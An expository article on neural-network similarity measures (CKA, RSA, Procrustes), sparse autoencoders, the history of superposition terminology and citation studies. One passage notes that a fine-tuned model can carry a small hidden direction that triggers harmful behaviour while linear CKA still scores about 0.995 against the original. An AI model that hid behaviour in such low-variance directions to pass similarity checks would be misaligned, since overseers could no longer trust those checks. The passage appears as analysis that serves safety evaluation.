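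Before CKA, researchers had compared deep networks using canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling introduced in 1936. CCA finds the pair of mixtures of units, one from each network, that correlate best, then the next best pair, and so on. In 2017 Maithra Raghu and colleagues proposed SVCCA, which discards the directions in which each network's activity varies least, applies CCA to the rest, and averages the correlations to give a similarity score. CCA ignores how strongly a network's activity varies along each direction. One argument for this is that the next layer can undo any stretching or squeezing.

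*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) proved that any measure that ignores such stretching gives two networks the same score against any third network if both have at least as many independently varying units as there are stimuli. CKA does not have this limitation because it uses inner products, which depend on lengths and angles that stretching can change.

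As a simple check, Kornblith and colleagues also trained ten copies of a 10-layer image network from different starting weights. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another copy, which should be the layer at the same depth.

| Measure | Correct layer found (%) |
|---|---|
| CCA, average correlation | 1.4 |
| SVCCA, average correlation | 9.9 |
| SVCCA, average squared correlation | 15.1 |
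| Linear regression | 45.4 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 |

The gap was much smaller for transformers, where every measure found the right layer reasonably often. CKA also showed that in a network eight times deeper than the original, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's. Classifiers trained on successive layers stopped improving before the halfway point, which confirmed that the later layers added little.

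CKA, like RSA, clearly borrows from earlier work. Kornblith and colleagues cite work by Cristianini, Cortes, Edelman, and Laakso and Cottrell, as well as Kriegeskorte's RSA papers. They also state that linear CKA is the RV coefficient, and that both match a coefficient the psychologist Ledyard Tucker described in 1951. For SVCCA, they list papers from 2003 and 2015 that already combined its two steps.

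### Why RSA and CKA are nearly the same

RSA users usually compare tables of distances and CKA users compare tables of inner products, and the two methods usually give different numbers. To see why, suppose each system has a single unit, with centred responses to three stimuli of (1, 0, −1) in the first system and (2, −1, −1) in the second.

With one unit per system, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the two lists of responses. The products of matching entries add up to 2 + 0 + 1 = 3, and the squared entries add up to 2 in the first list and 6 in the second:

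$$\text{CKA} = \frac{3^2}{2 \times 6} = 0.75$$

For RSA, we need the squared distance between each pair of stimuli.

| Pair of stimuli | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 9 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.5. Some RSA users instead take the cosine of the angle between them, which gives 45/54, or 0.83. The same data have produced three different scores. *ReSi* (2024), a benchmark for such measures, describes RSA as a method with two free choices, one for comparing stimuli within a system and one for comparing the resulting tables. Scores from two RSA studies may therefore not be comparable either.

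The disagreement with CKA disappears if we centre the distance tables before taking the cosine. To centre a table, subtract from each entry the average of its row and the average of its column, then add back the overall average. For the first system this gives

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0&1&4\\1&0&1\\4&1&0 \end{pmatrix} \;\longrightarrow\; \begin{pmatrix} -2&0&2\\0&0&0\\2&0&-2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The result is the first system's table of inner products multiplied by −2, and the same is true for the second system. Multiplying both tables by −2 doesn't change the cosine between them, so the score is again 0.75.

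Williams (2024), in *Equivalence between representational similarity analysis, centered kernel alignment, and canonical correlations analysis*, showed that this holds in general. The squared distance between stimuli *i* and *j* is

$$D_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

The first term is constant along row *i* and the second is constant down column *j*, so centring removes both and leaves −2 times the centred *K*. RSA with squared distances, centring and a cosine is therefore linear CKA.

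*An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment* (Williams, 2025), a shorter version, extends the result to nonlinear kernels. One popular kernel turns distances into similarities that fall towards zero as the distance grows. Using it in CKA amounts to flattening out the large distances in an RSA table, which RSA researchers had proposed separately in 2024 as topological RSA. The proof does not cover the variants of RSA that compare ranks.

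Centring also changes how to read a score. Suppose the second system's responses are (1, −2, 1) instead. They are uncorrelated with (1, 0, −1), so CKA is 0. The cosine of the uncentred distances is 1/3, and Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane can give a lower value. The Pearson correlation of the same distances is −1. Depending on which score they saw, a reader could conclude that the systems are unrelated, somewhat alike or exactly opposed.

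The choice between RSA and CKA often matters less in real data. *Shared representations in brains and models reveal a two-route cortical organization* (2025) measured the alignment of many brain regions with both methods, and the results correlated at 0.91. CKA still gave higher scores to one part of the visual system and lower scores to the early visual areas than RSA did.

Williams wrote in 2024 that researchers seemed to have overlooked this connection, and in 2025 that they had overlooked "or at least underappreciated" it. The second description fits the record better, because *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021), by Williams, Kornblith and two colleagues, had already called the methods closely related and compared their formulas. Williams also credits mathematicians working on other problems, including Dino Sejdinovic and colleagues, with publishing essentially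 the same result in 2013. Kornblith and colleagues cited that 2013 paper in 2019 for an equivalence between a kernel-based measure and a distance-based one. People who knew both methods therefore had access to all the parts, and the missing step took a few lines of algebra.

Williams suggests that people took RSA and CKA for distinct methods because separate communities used them and rarely cited each other. As a result, the two communities duplicated work on the same statistical problems. Cortes and colleagues worked out how many stimuli one needs to estimate CKA accurately, and RSA users can now apply that result. CKA users can also use the statistical tests that Schütt et al. (2023) developed for RSA. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) already uses the equivalence to extend its results on CKA to centred RSA.

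### Shape distances

Another family of measures is based on Procrustes analysis, in which the researcher rotates or reflects one system's arrangement of stimuli to fit the other's as closely as possible, then measures the remaining mismatch. In the example with responses (1, 0, −1) and (2, −1, −1), each system has one dimension, so the only possible adjustment is to flip the sign, and no flip is needed. The shape distance is the angle between the two lists, which has a cosine of $3/\sqrt{12}$, or 0.87, and is therefore 30 degrees.

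Unlike a CKA score, the shape distance obeys the triangle inequality, so the distance between two networks is never greater than the sum of their distances to a third. This property matters when clustering a large collection of networks. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) found another equivalence between measures, showing that after a simple transformation, the shape distance gives the same result as the normalized Bures similarity, which, like RSA and CKA, compares tables of similarities and involves no explicit rotation. They described the field as a "fragmented research landscape", and a survey from the same year counted over thirty measures.

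### Scores that are high by chance

The CKA score of 0.75 in the example is no evidence that the two systems are related, even though it seems high. Three responses can be matched to three stimuli in six ways. If we shuffle the second system's responses, four of the six orders give 0.75 and the other two give 0, so unrelated systems would score 0.5 on average.

More stimuli reduce this problem, but more units bring it back. Suppose two networks have *p* units each and produce nothing but independent random noise in response to *n* stimuli. The inner product of a pattern with itself is always positive, and it grows with the number of units. Both tables therefore have large positive numbers along the diagonal, and the formula counts this as agreement. For large tables the expected score is roughly

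$$\text{CKA for pure noise} \approx \frac{p}{p+n}$$

With 1,000 stimuli, two unrelated networks of 1,000 units would score about 0.5, and two of 4,000 units about 0.8. Units in real networks tend to vary together, which makes the effect smaller, but wide networks still score as more similar than they are.

Statisticians, machine learning researchers and neuroscientists each developed corrections. Statisticians working with high-dimensional data introduced a modified RV coefficient that leaves out the diagonal. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) cites that work and a study that had applied the modified coefficient to image networks. Machine learning researchers had an unbiased estimate of CKA's numerator from 2007. Kornblith and colleagues mentioned it in 2019 but gave the biased formula for CKA.

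Neuroscientists were more concerned about noise in their measurements. Random error makes two patterns look further apart than they are, so many RSA users measure each difference in two separate runs and multiply the results, which lets the errors average out. The blood-oxygen signal in a brain scan causes a subtler problem because it lasts for many seconds, so responses to successive stimuli overlap. When researchers separate the responses by regression, the errors for neighbouring stimuli are correlated, and an RSA table can show structure that comes from the timing of the experiment. In *Representational structure or task structure?*, Cai, Schuck and colleagues (2019) proposed a Bayesian method that addresses this by estimating the similarities directly. A correction for the number of units would not solve this problem, so the two fields had good reason to work separately here.

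### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Chance agreement became important in a debate about whether AI models are growing more alike. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, the idea that neural networks' representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks scale up. Their most striking evidence was that the more capable a language model was, the more closely its arrangement of captions resembled a vision model's arrangement of the matching pictures.

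More capable models also tend to be wider and deeper. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) argued that both width and depth could produce the trend. Width raises scores in the way just described. Depth raises them because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, while two 48-layer models give 2,304.

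Gröger and colleagues corrected for both with a single procedure:

1. Calculate the score *s* as usual, including the search for the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the second model's stimuli, using the same order for all its layers, and repeat the whole calculation. Do this many times, for example 200.
3. Find the threshold $\tau$ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Rescale the original score so that the threshold becomes 0 and perfect similarity stays at 1:

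$$s_{\text{calibrated}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\; 0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. In the example with three stimuli, the threshold would be 0.75 and the calibrated score 0. Kriegeskorte and colleagues shuffled stimulus labels the same way in 2008, but only to test whether a correlation was significant. Gröger and colleagues also cite a 2002 guide to shuffling tests in brain imaging, so they partly borrowed this correction from neuroscience.

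They then repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison using 1,024 image-text pairs and 204 model pairs. The table gives the correlation between each similarity score and the language model's ability.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Shared nearest neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

The last measure takes each stimulus, finds the ten stimuli closest to it in each model, and counts how many appear on both lists. Huh and colleagues had introduced it for this purpose. For unrelated models the expected overlap is 10 out of 1,023, or about 1%, regardless of the models' width, so there was little to correct. Comparisons between video models and language models gave the same pattern, provided the video models were large enough.

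Gröger and colleagues concluded that capable models increasingly agree about which stimuli are neighbours, but not about how far apart they are. A version of CKA that counts only small distances showed no alignment after calibration. They call this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, after Plato's student, and present it as a refinement of the original. Their statement that the global trend "largely disappears" is somewhat strong for a correlation that is still 0.45. Failing to find global convergence in these models also does not prove there is none. The three families of language models tested date from 2022 and 2023, so it is an open question whether the much stronger models released since have converged further.

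### What a high score implies

Similarity scores have a direct connection with decoders, which Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, set out to explain. For linear CKA it takes only a few steps. Give every stimulus a random label, and write the labels as a list *z*. A very simple decoder for the first network weights each unit by how well its activation goes along with the labels, $X^{\top}z$. For two classes of equal size, this is the difference of means. The decoder's predictions are $XX^{\top}z$, or *Kz*, and those of the matching decoder for the second network are *Lz*. If the labels are independent with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, the average agreement between the two sets of predictions is

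$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Kz)\cdot(Lz)\big] = \sum_{ij}K_{ij}L_{ij}$$

This is the numerator of CKA, so a high score means that simple decoders trained on the two networks would make similar predictions, averaged over every way of labelling the stimuli. The same calculation with fully fitted linear decoders leads to CCA. Comparing decoders also explains the weakness that Kornblith and colleagues proved. When a network has as many independent units as there are stimuli, a fully fitted decoder can reproduce any labels, so all such networks appear to match.

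Almudévar and Ortega made a similar connection through usable information, the amount of information a restricted family of predictors can extract. In their experiments, CKA, RSA and Procrustes scores behaved like estimates of usable information, each for a different family of predictors. Two representations can therefore appear different when measured with a rigid family of predictors and identical with a more flexible one. Almudévar and Ortega also proved that if two networks preserve exactly the same information about the input, they carry the same information about every task that depends only on the input. But networks that perform one task equally well can preserve different information about the input. For example, two networks might recognise handwritten digits equally well while one also encodes the thickness of the pen stroke and the other its slant.

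Safety researchers use similarity scores mainly to judge whether a finding about one model is likely to hold for another. An explanation of a circuit, or a probe that detects deception, is more useful if other models have similar representations. In 2024, for example, Michael Lan and colleagues used SVCCA and RSA to compare the features learned by different language models. Researchers also compare a model before and after further training, such as training meant to remove dangerous knowledge, to see whether its representations changed or only its answers.

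For this last purpose a high score offers little reassurance. Kornblith and colleagues showed that linear CKA weights each direction by how much of the network's activity varies along it, so small directions hardly count. Suppose a model's activity varies along a single direction, and that fine-tuning adds a second, independent one with a tenth of the variance, which triggers a harmful behaviour. The CKA score between the old model and the new one would be

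$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+0.1^2}} \approx 0.995$$

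## Sparse codes and features that share neurons

A similarity score compares two representations as wholes and doesn't show what any direction in them stands for. Looking at single units often doesn't help either, because many respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

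Since 2023 many researchers have described a network's activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Neuroscientists developed the method in the 1990s as a theory of the visual cortex, and language model researchers borrowed it. The related idea that each unit helps encode many features has at least five names, and researchers disagree about whether the latest ones were necessary.

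### Sparse coding in the visual cortex

In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field asked whether the edge-detecting cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found are what an efficient description of natural scenes would require. They assumed that a small patch of an image, *x*, is a weighted sum of patterns $\phi_i$ from a dictionary, and that most of the weights $a_i$ are close to zero. In its most common form, *sparse coding* looks for the dictionary and weights that minimise

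$$\Big\| x - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i \Big\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding the patch, and the second is a penalty on using many patterns. Olshausen and Field tried several penalties, including this one, which sets small weights to exactly zero. If a patch contains a single pattern of length 1 with strength *s*, the best weight is $s - \lambda/2$, or zero if *s* is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a strength of 1 gives a weight of 0.9, and a strength of 0.08 gives a weight of 0.

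Training alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the dictionary fixed and search for the best weights for each patch.
2. Keep the weights fixed and adjust the dictionary slightly to reduce the remaining error.

The patterns must also have a limited size, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by enlarging the patterns and shrinking the weights.

When Olshausen and Field ran this on photographs of natural scenes, it learned a dictionary of short stripes, each with its own position, angle and width. These closely resembled the preferred stimuli of Hubel and Wiesel's cells, though the objective has no term for edges. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation and has no sparsity penalty, gives patterns that spread over the whole patch. The result gives a reason why a visual system might have such cells, though it doesn't prove that the cortex minimises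 this objective.

In 1997 Olshausen and Field studied *overcomplete* dictionaries, which have more patterns than an image patch has dimensions. Infinitely many combinations of these patterns rebuild each patch exactly, and the penalty selects a sparse one.

### Three features in two units

An overcomplete dictionary makes sense for an artificial network only if the network stores more features than it has units. A small example shows how it could. Suppose that a layer has two units and stores three features as directions 120 degrees apart:

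$$d_1 = (1,\,0), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad d_3 = \left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

The layer's activity is the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature, the next layer takes the inner product of the activity with that feature's direction and sets negative results to zero, as a ReLU unit does.

| Active features | Activity | Inner products with $d_1, d_2, d_3$ | Features read |
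|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (½, √3/2) | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the next layer reads it exactly. When two are active, it reads each at half strength, and when three are active, they cancel out completely. The arrangement therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together. If each is active 1% of the time, independently of the others, the reading is wrong in about 1% of the cases where any feature is active. If each is active half the time, it is wrong in 57% of them.

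In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to test whether they would learn to store more features than they had dimensions, an arrangement the paper calls *superposition*. One network had to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually active, it kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Other small networks arranged features as triangles and tetrahedra.

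Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI repeated parts of this work and got the same basic results. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that it is much less certain how far these results apply to large models. Large layers do have room for far more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues wrote that superposition "isn't a novel idea" and linked it to neuroscience and to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. They also described finding the features of a trained network as a fairly standard sparse coding problem.

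### What a sparse autoencoder changes

A sparse autoencoder replaces part of Olshausen and Field's procedure with a small network. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder turns the activity *x* into feature activations *f*, and a decoder rebuilds the activity from them:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

Training minimises $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$. The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary, so this is the sparse coding objective with weights $f_i$ that cannot be negative. Sparse coding finds these weights by running a new search for every input, whereas the encoder estimates them in one step. Bricken and colleagues call the encoder an "amortized" approximation, meaning that training it once replaces the separate searches.

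The approximation loses accuracy when features overlap. In the second row of the table, a search for the smallest non-negative weights that rebuild (½, √3/2) gives the correct values, 1, 1 and 0. No encoder of this form can get all such cases right. For feature 1 to get its full value whether or not feature 2 or 3 is also active, the encoder's weight vector for feature 1 would have to be perpendicular to both of their directions. The only such vector in the plane is zero, which would give the same output for every input.

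Bricken and colleagues saw this weakness as partly an advantage. A powerful search might find features that the language model cannot use, because its layers also have to read features in a single step. They also wanted to train on 8 billion activation vectors, for which an autoencoder was more practical.

The encoder and decoder can use different directions for the same feature. In a replication, Neel Nanda found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between the two. In a comment published with the paper, Nanda explained that the encoder has to detect a feature while avoiding interference from similar ones, whereas the decoder has to represent the feature itself. Haufe's group had drawn the same distinction, between a filter and a pattern, in brain recordings ten years earlier.

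Sparse autoencoders existed before 2023. *Position* (2025), a paper on their uses, mentions work on images by Adam Coates and Andrew Ng in 2011 and by Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey in 2014, in which the learned features again included edges. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) still describes the same basic design, with an encoder, a decoder and a sparsity constraint.

### From word vectors to language models

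Sparse coding reached language research through word vectors, lists of a few hundred numbers that represent a word's typical contexts. Manaal Faruqui and colleagues applied it to them in 2015. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, then used it to explain how one vector can hold several meanings. They argued that the vector for "tie" is a weighted sum of the vectors its separate senses would have:

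$$v_{\text{tie}} \approx \alpha_1 v_{\text{clothing}} + \alpha_2 v_{\text{drawn match}} + \cdots$$

In their theory, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that have that sense. To test this, they merged pairs of unrelated words into artificial ambiguous words and learned new vectors. With ten merged pairs, the average cosine similarity between the new vectors and the predicted ones was about 0.9. When they merged about 90% of the vocabulary, the average was still above 0.7.

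To find the senses, Arora and colleagues ran what they called "just *sparse coding*". They represented each word's vector of 300 numbers as a combination of at most five entries from a dictionary of about 2,000. For "tie", the entries corresponded to clothing, league seasons, drawn matches, electrical wiring and, mistakenly, opera singers. In another test, the program picked out a word's real senses from a list of 20 about as well as graduate students who were not native speakers of English.

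Subramanian, Pruthi and colleagues (2017), in *SPINE*, replaced the search with a sparse autoencoder that turned 300 numbers into 1,000 features. They then asked people to find an intruder mixed in with the four words that activated a feature most. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. For one set of word vectors, people succeeded 23% of the time with the original dimensions, 28% with Faruqui's sparse coding and 68% with the autoencoder. The autoencoder used a different penalty from the one above, which had worked less well, so the comparison does not show that encoders are generally better than searches.

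In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) moved from word vectors to a transformer, the language model BERT. They learned one dictionary for all 12 layers and searched for the weights of its entries separately for each input. One entry became specific to "left" as a verb by the fourth layer. A classifier using only this entry's weight told the verb from other uses of the word about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech (F1 scores of 96.5 and 96.3).

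Olshausen co-authored that paper, so sparse coding came to transformers directly from one of its inventors. But the paper's reference list includes neither the 1996 nor the 1997 paper by Olshausen and Field, so someone judging by the references alone might have suspected a reinvention.

After Elhage and colleagues suggested sparse coding as a way to undo superposition, two groups tried sparse autoencoders in parallel and published within weeks of each other. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues built on a 2022 report by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge in their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). To measure how interpretable a feature was, they had one language model describe it from examples and another predict its activations from the description. In the early layers of a small model, the features scored much better than single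 units or principal components. The advantage shrank in deeper layers and was minimal in the last.

The dictionary was also incomplete. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced one layer's activity with the version rebuilt from the dictionary, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, mostly using a dictionary of 4,096 features. They trained a second transformer from a different random start and looked for each feature's closest match there. The median correlation was 0.72 for features and 0.46 for neurons, so the features were more reproducible.

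In a control experiment, an autoencoder trained on a transformer with random weights got a higher automated interpretability score than one trained on a trained transformer, because many of its features simply detected a single token. A feature can therefore be easy to describe without showing anything the model has learned. Later researchers found that simpler methods often beat sparse autoencoders on practical tasks.

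| Work | Activity studied | How it finds the weights | Links to earlier work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Word vectors | Search | Cites Faruqui, and Olshausen and Field |
| Subramanian and colleagues | Word vectors | Encoder | Cites Faruqui and lecture notes by Ng |
| Yun and colleagues | BERT | Search | Cites Faruqui and Arora; Olshausen is a co-author |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Small language models | Encoder | Cites Yun, and Olshausen and Field |
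| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Encoder | Credits Faruqui, Arora, Subramanian and Yun; thanks Olshausen for comments |

Together, these links show that the method was borrowed. The weakest link is *SPINE*, which cites Faruqui's sparse coding and a 2007 paper on sparse coding algorithms, but neither Olshausen and Field nor Arora. The two 2023 papers are closer to Merton's multiples, since two groups took up the same problem as soon as it seemed solvable. Bricken and colleagues, who published second, acknowledged the other group's parallel work.

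### Five names for shared units

The history of the idea that several features share a unit is less tidy. Neuroscientists and connectionists had long talked of *distributed* codes, in which many units take part in representing each item. In 1989 Simon Thorpe compared several ways for on-off neurons to represent 16 objects, made from four shapes and four colours:

- A local code has 16 neurons, one for each combination, such as "red triangle".
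- A semi-local code has eight neurons, four for shapes and four for colours.
- A highly distributed code has four neurons and gives each object its own on-off pattern, since four neurons allow 16 patterns.

In *Distributed Representations*, Olah (2023) pointed out that the second and third codes save neurons for different reasons. The eight-neuron code describes each object by combining independent features, which Olah calls composition. The four-neuron code represents more items than it has neurons, which is superposition. It can represent only one object at a time, and a later neuron usually can't pick out all the red objects by adding up its inputs. Thorpe's fourth code, the semi-distributed one, uses both strategies. "Distributed" can therefore refer to composition or superposition. Olah did not claim to be the first to notice this and asked readers to send any earlier work that had.

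The term *entanglement* comes from machine learning. In 2012 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for representations that "disentangle the factors of variation", so that one unit might encode an object's angle and another the lighting. A unit that responds to both is entangled. Researchers in this tradition usually look for no more factors than the representation has dimensions.

*Polysemanticity* describes nearly the same observation. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues used the word for neurons in image networks that respond to several unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They suggested superposition as the explanation, but a unit can be polysemantic without it. Suppose two units carry two features as $f_1 + f_2$ and $f_1 - f_2$. Each unit responds to both features, yet half the sum of the units gives $f_1$ and half the difference gives $f_2$,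 with no interference.

Bricken and colleagues found another reason that units become polysemantic. Suppose that exactly one of four equally likely features is present, each feature determines a different next word, and the model has a single on-off neuron. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the model can predict the next word with certainty when that feature is present, but otherwise has to split its probability equally among three words. Its average loss is $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for two of the features, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron. Networks they forced to use very few neurons at a time still had polysemantic neurons, so they decided to analyse ordinary networks with dictionaries instead.

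*Mixed selectivity* is the neuroscientists' term for neurons that respond to combinations of variables. In 2013 Mattia Rigotti and colleagues analysed recordings from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys performing a memory task. They emphasised nonlinear mixtures, in which a neuron's response to a combination is not the sum of its responses to the parts. Such neurons can make a later neuron's job easier. For example, a linear predictor cannot get the XOR of two on-off units *A* and *B* from those units alone, but it can if a third unit fires only when both are on:

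$$\text{XOR} = A + B - 2AB$$

The mixed unit gives the activity an extra dimension. Rigotti's group found that the activity had fewer dimensions on trials where the monkeys made mistakes, which suggests that the extra dimensions helped them do the task. Superposition instead fits many features into few dimensions, which makes the features interfere with each other. A neuron that responds to two variables could reflect either, so a neuroscientist who equates mixed selectivity with superposition could misjudge what the mixing is for.

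| Term | What it describes | Does it require more features than units? |
|---|---|---|
| Distributed coding | Many units help to represent each item | No |
| Entanglement | One unit mixes several factors | No |
| Mixed selectivity | One neuron responds to a combination of variables | No |
| Polysemanticity | One unit responds to unrelated features | No |
| Superposition | The features outnumber the dimensions that hold them | Yes |

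Elhage and colleagues mention a neuroscience hypothesis that is closer to superposition. Under this hypothesis, a brain area computes with a sparse code but compresses the code to send it to other areas along a limited number of nerve fibres.

Arora and colleagues had already used the word "superposition" in 2016 for word senses that share a vector, with more dictionary entries than dimensions. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues discussed the idea's origins and mentioned the 2020 work and a proposal for storing several whole models in one network, but not Arora. Bricken and colleagues, several of whom had worked on the 2022 paper, credited Arora a year later.

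### The dispute over the names

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that the new vocabulary had done harm, as part of a wider complaint that safety researchers neglected outside work. Casper wrote that two groups were now studying the same problem separately, mainstream researchers under the name entanglement and safety researchers under the names polysemanticity and superposition. The articles that introduced polysemantic neurons to the safety community, in 2017 and 2020, barely discussed the existing literature, and Casper suspected that newcomers who learned the new terms never found the older papers.

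Casper gave the example of a 2022 Anthropic paper that introduced an activation function that makes the neurons in a layer compete, to make them more interpretable. Competition between neurons was already a well-known remedy for entanglement, and AlexNet had used a form of it ten years earlier. Casper thought the paper discussed such work too little and so made its technique look newer than it was.

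Casper also conceded that the 2017 and 2020 articles seemed to have been written with knowledge of the entanglement literature, and that *Toy Models of Superposition* discussed related work much more thoroughly. The case therefore can't be called an independent reinvention by the definitions used here. Casper objected to the effect on later researchers, which does not depend on what the original authors knew.

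Some readers disagreed. One thought reframing and reinventing ideas is valuable in itself. Another did not think it was necessarily bad for two groups to work on the same idea under different names.

Casper answered that the difference in terminology had confused him, and that the disentanglement literature had produced useful methods for building more interpretable networks while the safety community had not. His confusion is direct evidence of some harm, though from only one person.

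The second reader replied that groups within a field normally use different terms, and that this is a problem only when it comes from isolation and causes confusion or wasted work. To show that a difference in terms is a problem, a critic would have to give an example of avoidable confusion, or a specific result that one group presented as new after another had published it. The reader added that groups work on the same concept far more often than they do the same technical work.

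Casper has a good case against the word "polysemantic", which adds little to "entangled" when applied to a single unit, but superposition is a more specific claim. If a layer has no more factors than dimensions, a researcher can hope to give each factor its own unit. If it has many more, giving each factor its own unit would mean discarding most of them. Elhage and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason why disentangling representations has proved difficult.

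The older literature contained a method that safety researchers could use. Makhzani and Frey's autoencoder keeps only the *k* most active features for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it doesn't need a sparsity penalty, which would shrink the activations of the remaining features. Bricken and colleagues listed it in 2023 among methods for disentanglement. In 2024 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI cited it and used it for a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's activations.

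## Who cites whom: what citation studies have measured

Casper's complaint that safety researchers neglect outside work rested on a handful of papers. Bibliometric researchers count citations and co-authors across thousands of papers, so they can check whether such neglect is common. They have measured which fields language researchers cite, how AI has spread through neuroscience, and how often AI safety and AI ethics researchers write papers together. But nobody seems to have published a count of citations between mechanistic interpretability and neuroscience, so the evidence about those two fields is indirect.

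### Which fields language researchers cite

Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2023), in *We are Who We Cite*, analysed 76,745 papers on natural language processing and the 3.1 million citations in them. The papers came from the ACL Anthology, the archive of the field's main conferences. A classifier with an accuracy of 86% sorted the cited papers into 23 broad fields. To sum up the variety in one number, Wahle and colleagues used a diversity index. If $p_f$ is the share of citations that go to field *f*, the index is

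$$1 - \sum_f p_f^2$$

This measure is the chance that two citations picked at random go to different fields. It is 0 if all citations go to one field, 0.5 if they are split evenly between two, and 0.96 if they are spread evenly over all 23. Ecologists have long used the same formula, called the Gini–Simpson index, to measure the variety of species in a habitat.

In the headline result, the index fell from 0.58 in 1980 to 0.31 in 2022, but it is not entirely clear which citations these figures describe. In their detailed results, Wahle and colleagues give almost the same figures, 0.59 and 0.31, for *incoming* citations, which other papers make to language research. For outgoing citations they report a fall of 0.18 by 2020, or about 30%, which would leave the index near 0.42. Yet they also report that 83% of outgoing citations in 2020 went to computer science, which would cap the index at 1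 − 0.83², or 0.31. The exact values are therefore uncertain, but the outgoing index did fall, since computer science's share was only 54% in 1990. Over the same four decades, the average outgoing index for all 23 fields rose slightly.

Psychology received 2.6% of the outgoing citations, and language researchers cited it five percentage points less than the average field does. Neuroscience is not one of the 23 fields. Its papers are scattered among others such as medicine, biology and psychology, so the study can't show how often language researchers cite it.

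Language researchers also cite one another more than they used to. In 1980, 5% of their citations went to other papers in the Anthology, compared with 40% in 2020. This rise doesn't necessarily mean the field is closing itself off, since 40% is about the average for all fields and there was little language research to cite in 1980. Wahle and colleagues suggest that the rise may also come from researchers citing recent language papers that in turn cite the outside source. A count of direct citations would miss ideas that crossed between fields this way.

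The trend also appears outside language research. In *The evolution of citation graphs in artificial intelligence research*, Frank, Wang and colleagues (2019) used records going back to 1950 and found that modern AI papers refer most to mathematics and computer science. They also report that AI research relies less and less on psychology and cognitive science, the fields where many of the connectionists worked.

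### Interpretability inside language processing

A narrow range of citations would matter less if few people read interpretability research. Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024), in *From Insights to Actions*, tested whether this is the case in natural language processing. They built a network of 185,384 papers, made up of all papers from the field's two leading conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023, and every paper that these cite or that cites them. They also surveyed 138 people in the field, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability.

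A few famous papers receive most of the citations, so averages are misleading. Mosbach and colleagues instead calculated how often a random interpretability paper has more citations than a random paper on another topic from the same year. Among papers from 2023, the interpretability paper had more citations than the machine translation paper in 57.1% of comparisons. Most citations to interpretability work came from papers on other topics, but this is also true of other topics in the field. Interpretability papers often lay on the shortest citation path between two other papers, and only papers on large language models did so more often.

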